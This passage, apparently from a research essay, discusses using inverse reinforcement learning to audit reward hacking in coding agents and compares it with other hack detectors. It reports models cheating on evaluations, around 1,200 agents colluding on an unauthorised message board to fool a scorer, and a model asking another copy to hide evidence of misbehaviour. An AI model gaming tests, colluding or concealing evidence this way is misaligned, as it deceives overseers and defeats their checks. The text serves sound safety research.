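Sapora and colleagues tested the method on BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks with instructions in words. They gave it eight expert demonstrations per task. The rival method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a neural network to tell the expert from the learner and uses its output as the reward. It had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The table shows how often agents succeeded after training on each reward, for a selection of tasks:

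| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object by location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The result in the fourth row is a warning for auditors. Sapora and colleagues report that their programs perfectly separated expert situations from negative ones on every BabyAI task, including on data held back from the search. Yet an agent trained on the program for matching doors succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. The program may have been wrong in situations the data did not cover, or correct but hard to learn from.

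GRACE did better than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of four simulated walking robots. On the fourth, a humanoid, GAIL's average score was 6,521 and GRACE's best was 5,921, although the paper says GRACE consistently matches or outperforms its rivals. Sapora and colleagues think the language model struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's position. They also recovered rewards for setting timers and stopwatches on an Android phone, but their negative examples came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the clock app would separate much of the data.

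To audit a coding agent, one could use the trained model's runs as the expert examples and the baseline's runs as the negative ones. If the resulting reward program rewarded passing tests without checking whether the tests had changed, a reader could see the gap in the code, without having to guess what a feature meant from the passages that activate it. But the choice of data would matter. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues kept only the last moment of each expert run, when the task was complete. In a hacked coding run, that moment may show only that every test has passed. It is also hard to write a short program that detects whether an essay is padded or a refusal is needless.

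### Hacking that evaluators have observed

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

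METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

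METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which suggests that the model cheated on every attempt. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It published the results under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

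In July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary of the report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days to get the automatic scorer to accept cheats. According to the passage quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

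In both cases, the models tried to raise a score without doing the task. But these scores came from evaluations, and the findings do not establish what reward the models were trained on. The models could have learned to cheat from a reward for passing tests or from a more general reward for finishing tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to help with this kind of question. However, these cases differ on almost every point from those Beigi and colleagues tested it on, which involved single responses, learned reward models and common hacks, with both the baseline and the trained model available.

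### When tests compute the reward

A reward model can favour padding, but tests don't favour hacks over honest solutions. If a program gets 1 for passing and 0 for failing, an honest solution and a hack each get 1 if they pass, so even a perfect reconstruction of that reward could not be used to tell them apart.

The formula for the optimum shows how the hacking spreads anyway. Take a β of 0.2, so that training multiplies the odds of any passing response against a failing one by exp(5), or about 148. Suppose the baseline hacks in 1 per cent of its responses on both an easy and a hard task:

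| Task | Honest pass, before | Hack, before | Honest pass, after | Hack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 1% | 86% | 9% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 57% |

The reward is the same in both rows, and training leaves the ratio of hacks to honest passes unchanged within each task. The model hacks more on the hard task only because its baseline rarely solved that task honestly. This fits METR's observation that cheating left no usable data for some of the longest tasks, though METR did not test this explanation.

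An auditor who inferred the reward here would learn that passing tests is rewarded, which the developers already knew. The inferred reward could still be useful if different features produced the same total, for example one for correct code and another for edited tests. IR³ splits the reward into features and might reveal this, but Beigi and colleagues did not try it on code. If training stopped short of the optimum, the inferred reward could also score hacks and honest passes differently, but that difference would not come from the training reward.

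### Long runs with tools

A coding agent writes a command, reads the result, and continues, often for dozens of steps. Write a_t for what the model writes at step t, o_t for the tool's reply, and h_t for everything before that step. The probability of a whole run is

∏_t π(a_t | h_t) · P(o_t | h_t, a_t).

The tools behave the same way whichever model uses them, so the second factor cancels in the log-ratio. This leaves only the probabilities of the model's own words, so an auditor with both sets of weights can still calculate the log-ratio exactly.

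However, the log-ratio no longer has to match the reward. Suppose an agent submits a program that passes an unreliable test half the time. A run that passes gets a reward of 1 and a run that fails gets 0, but the agent wrote the same text in both, so the log-ratios are equal. At the optimum, they reflect the submission's expected reward of 0.5. This problem disappears if the tools always give the same reply to the same command.

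Length causes more trouble because differences between the models add up across tokens. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the trained model and the baseline differed by about 0.046 nats per token. At that rate, a run with 20,000 model-written tokens would differ by more than 900 nats, while classifiers start to estimate probability ratios badly at around 20. The C-IRL network could identify the trained model's run from style alone, so it could fit its training data without learning much about hacking.

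One remedy would be to stop a run partway, have both models write the next step from the same point, and compare those steps. The differences would be small enough to learn from. But the inferred score would then measure how much a single step improves the agent's prospects, so it could miss a hack made up of many steps that each look ordinary.

The July incident is also harder to study because the agents acted together. The 1,200 agents on one message board are closer to one observation of group behaviour than to 1,200. To make a comparison, an auditor would have to run a similar group of baseline models, perhaps many times. SC Magazine UK reports that the investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits. Collecting enough responses to catch a rare hack also costs more, because each response is now a long agent run.

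### Auditors without the baseline model

For its June evaluation, METR received access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. The list does not include the version from before reinforcement learning that C-IRL requires. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model in the July incident was mainly an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so outsiders could not have sampled even the trained model.

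An outsider could substitute some other model for the baseline, such as an older public one. Writing π_s for the substitute, the result would be

log[π_E/π_s] = log[π_E/π₀] + log[π₀/π_s].

The last term does not depend on the training under study. Suppose the real baseline pads half its answers and reinforcement learning doesn't change this, while the substitute pads only a fifth. The auditor would infer a reward of about 1.4 for padding, although the true reward is zero. Murthy and colleagues found that the starting model strongly influences a model's values, which suggests that such errors could be large.

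Developers have the checkpoints the audit needs and could run it themselves or let outsiders run it on their premises. The six-day visit shows that a company can arrange outside access after an incident.

Even with full access, auditors can learn from a model's behaviour only if it behaves the same way during the audit as it does elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of cases in which the model asked another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was easy to see, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Likewise, if a model stopped hacking whenever it recognised an auditor's prompts, C-IRL would reconstruct a reward that showed no sign of hacking.

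### What existing detectors achieve on code

Any use of inverse reinforcement learning on coding agents would have to compete with simpler detectors. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that a hack usually takes less effort than doing the task. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, force the model to answer immediately, and check whether the answer earns the proxy reward. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning used. A model that needs 80 per cent of its reasoning before its answers earn any reward scores about 0.2, while one that can copy a leaked answer from the start scores close to 1.

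They trained small models on tasks with planted loopholes. In mathematics, for example, the problem's ID number gave away the answer. In programming, the prompt contained a solution that the model was told not to use. To label the hacks, they changed or removed the loophole and checked whether the model still succeeded. They compared their method with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. With a three-billion-parameter model and these leaked answers, the F1 scores were:

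| Task | Effort score | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The readers were open models from 2024, so current models might do better. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues grouped responses by effort score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model correctly identified the leaked ID numbers without the labelled hacks that IR³ needs.

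The effort score takes its threshold from the model before reinforcement learning, so it is no more useful than C-IRL to an outsider who lacks that model. It also needs the proxy reward to score the early answers, and it needs reasoning that can be cut short. When the reward accepted any program containing the word "else", the smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning, and neither detector could work. C-IRL could still compare such responses with the baseline's.

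Wang and colleagues also found that KL divergence rose similarly in hacking and honest models. The amount of change is therefore a poor sign of hacking, so a contrastive method has to identify what changed.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) also tests whether comparison helps a language model spot hacks. Its benchmark, which has the same name as Wang and colleagues' method, TRACE, consists of 517 coding conversations, 249 of which contain no hacks. A language model wrote the conversations, which average 26 turns, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it read one conversation at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several.

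The paper describes the second figure as the share of hacks detected, but defines it as a macro F1, which normally means the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest cases. On a set this evenly divided, a coin toss would score about 50 per cent, and a detector with no false alarms would reach 63 per cent if it caught only about a third of the hacks. The detectors were much better at identifying hacks that tampered with tests than hacks that could be recognised only by understanding what the user wanted. They also tended not to flag a hack if the user in the conversation had accepted the result.

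A user's approval would not affect C-IRL in that way, since it measures only what training made more common. But IR³'s AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 come from different hacks and a different measure, so they do not show which approach is better. Wang and colleagues' experiments would allow a direct comparison because they include a model from before training, one trained with the loophole, one trained without it, and a label for each hack. Researchers could run C-IRL on both trained models and check whether the features it flags in the model trained with the loophole are absent from the other.
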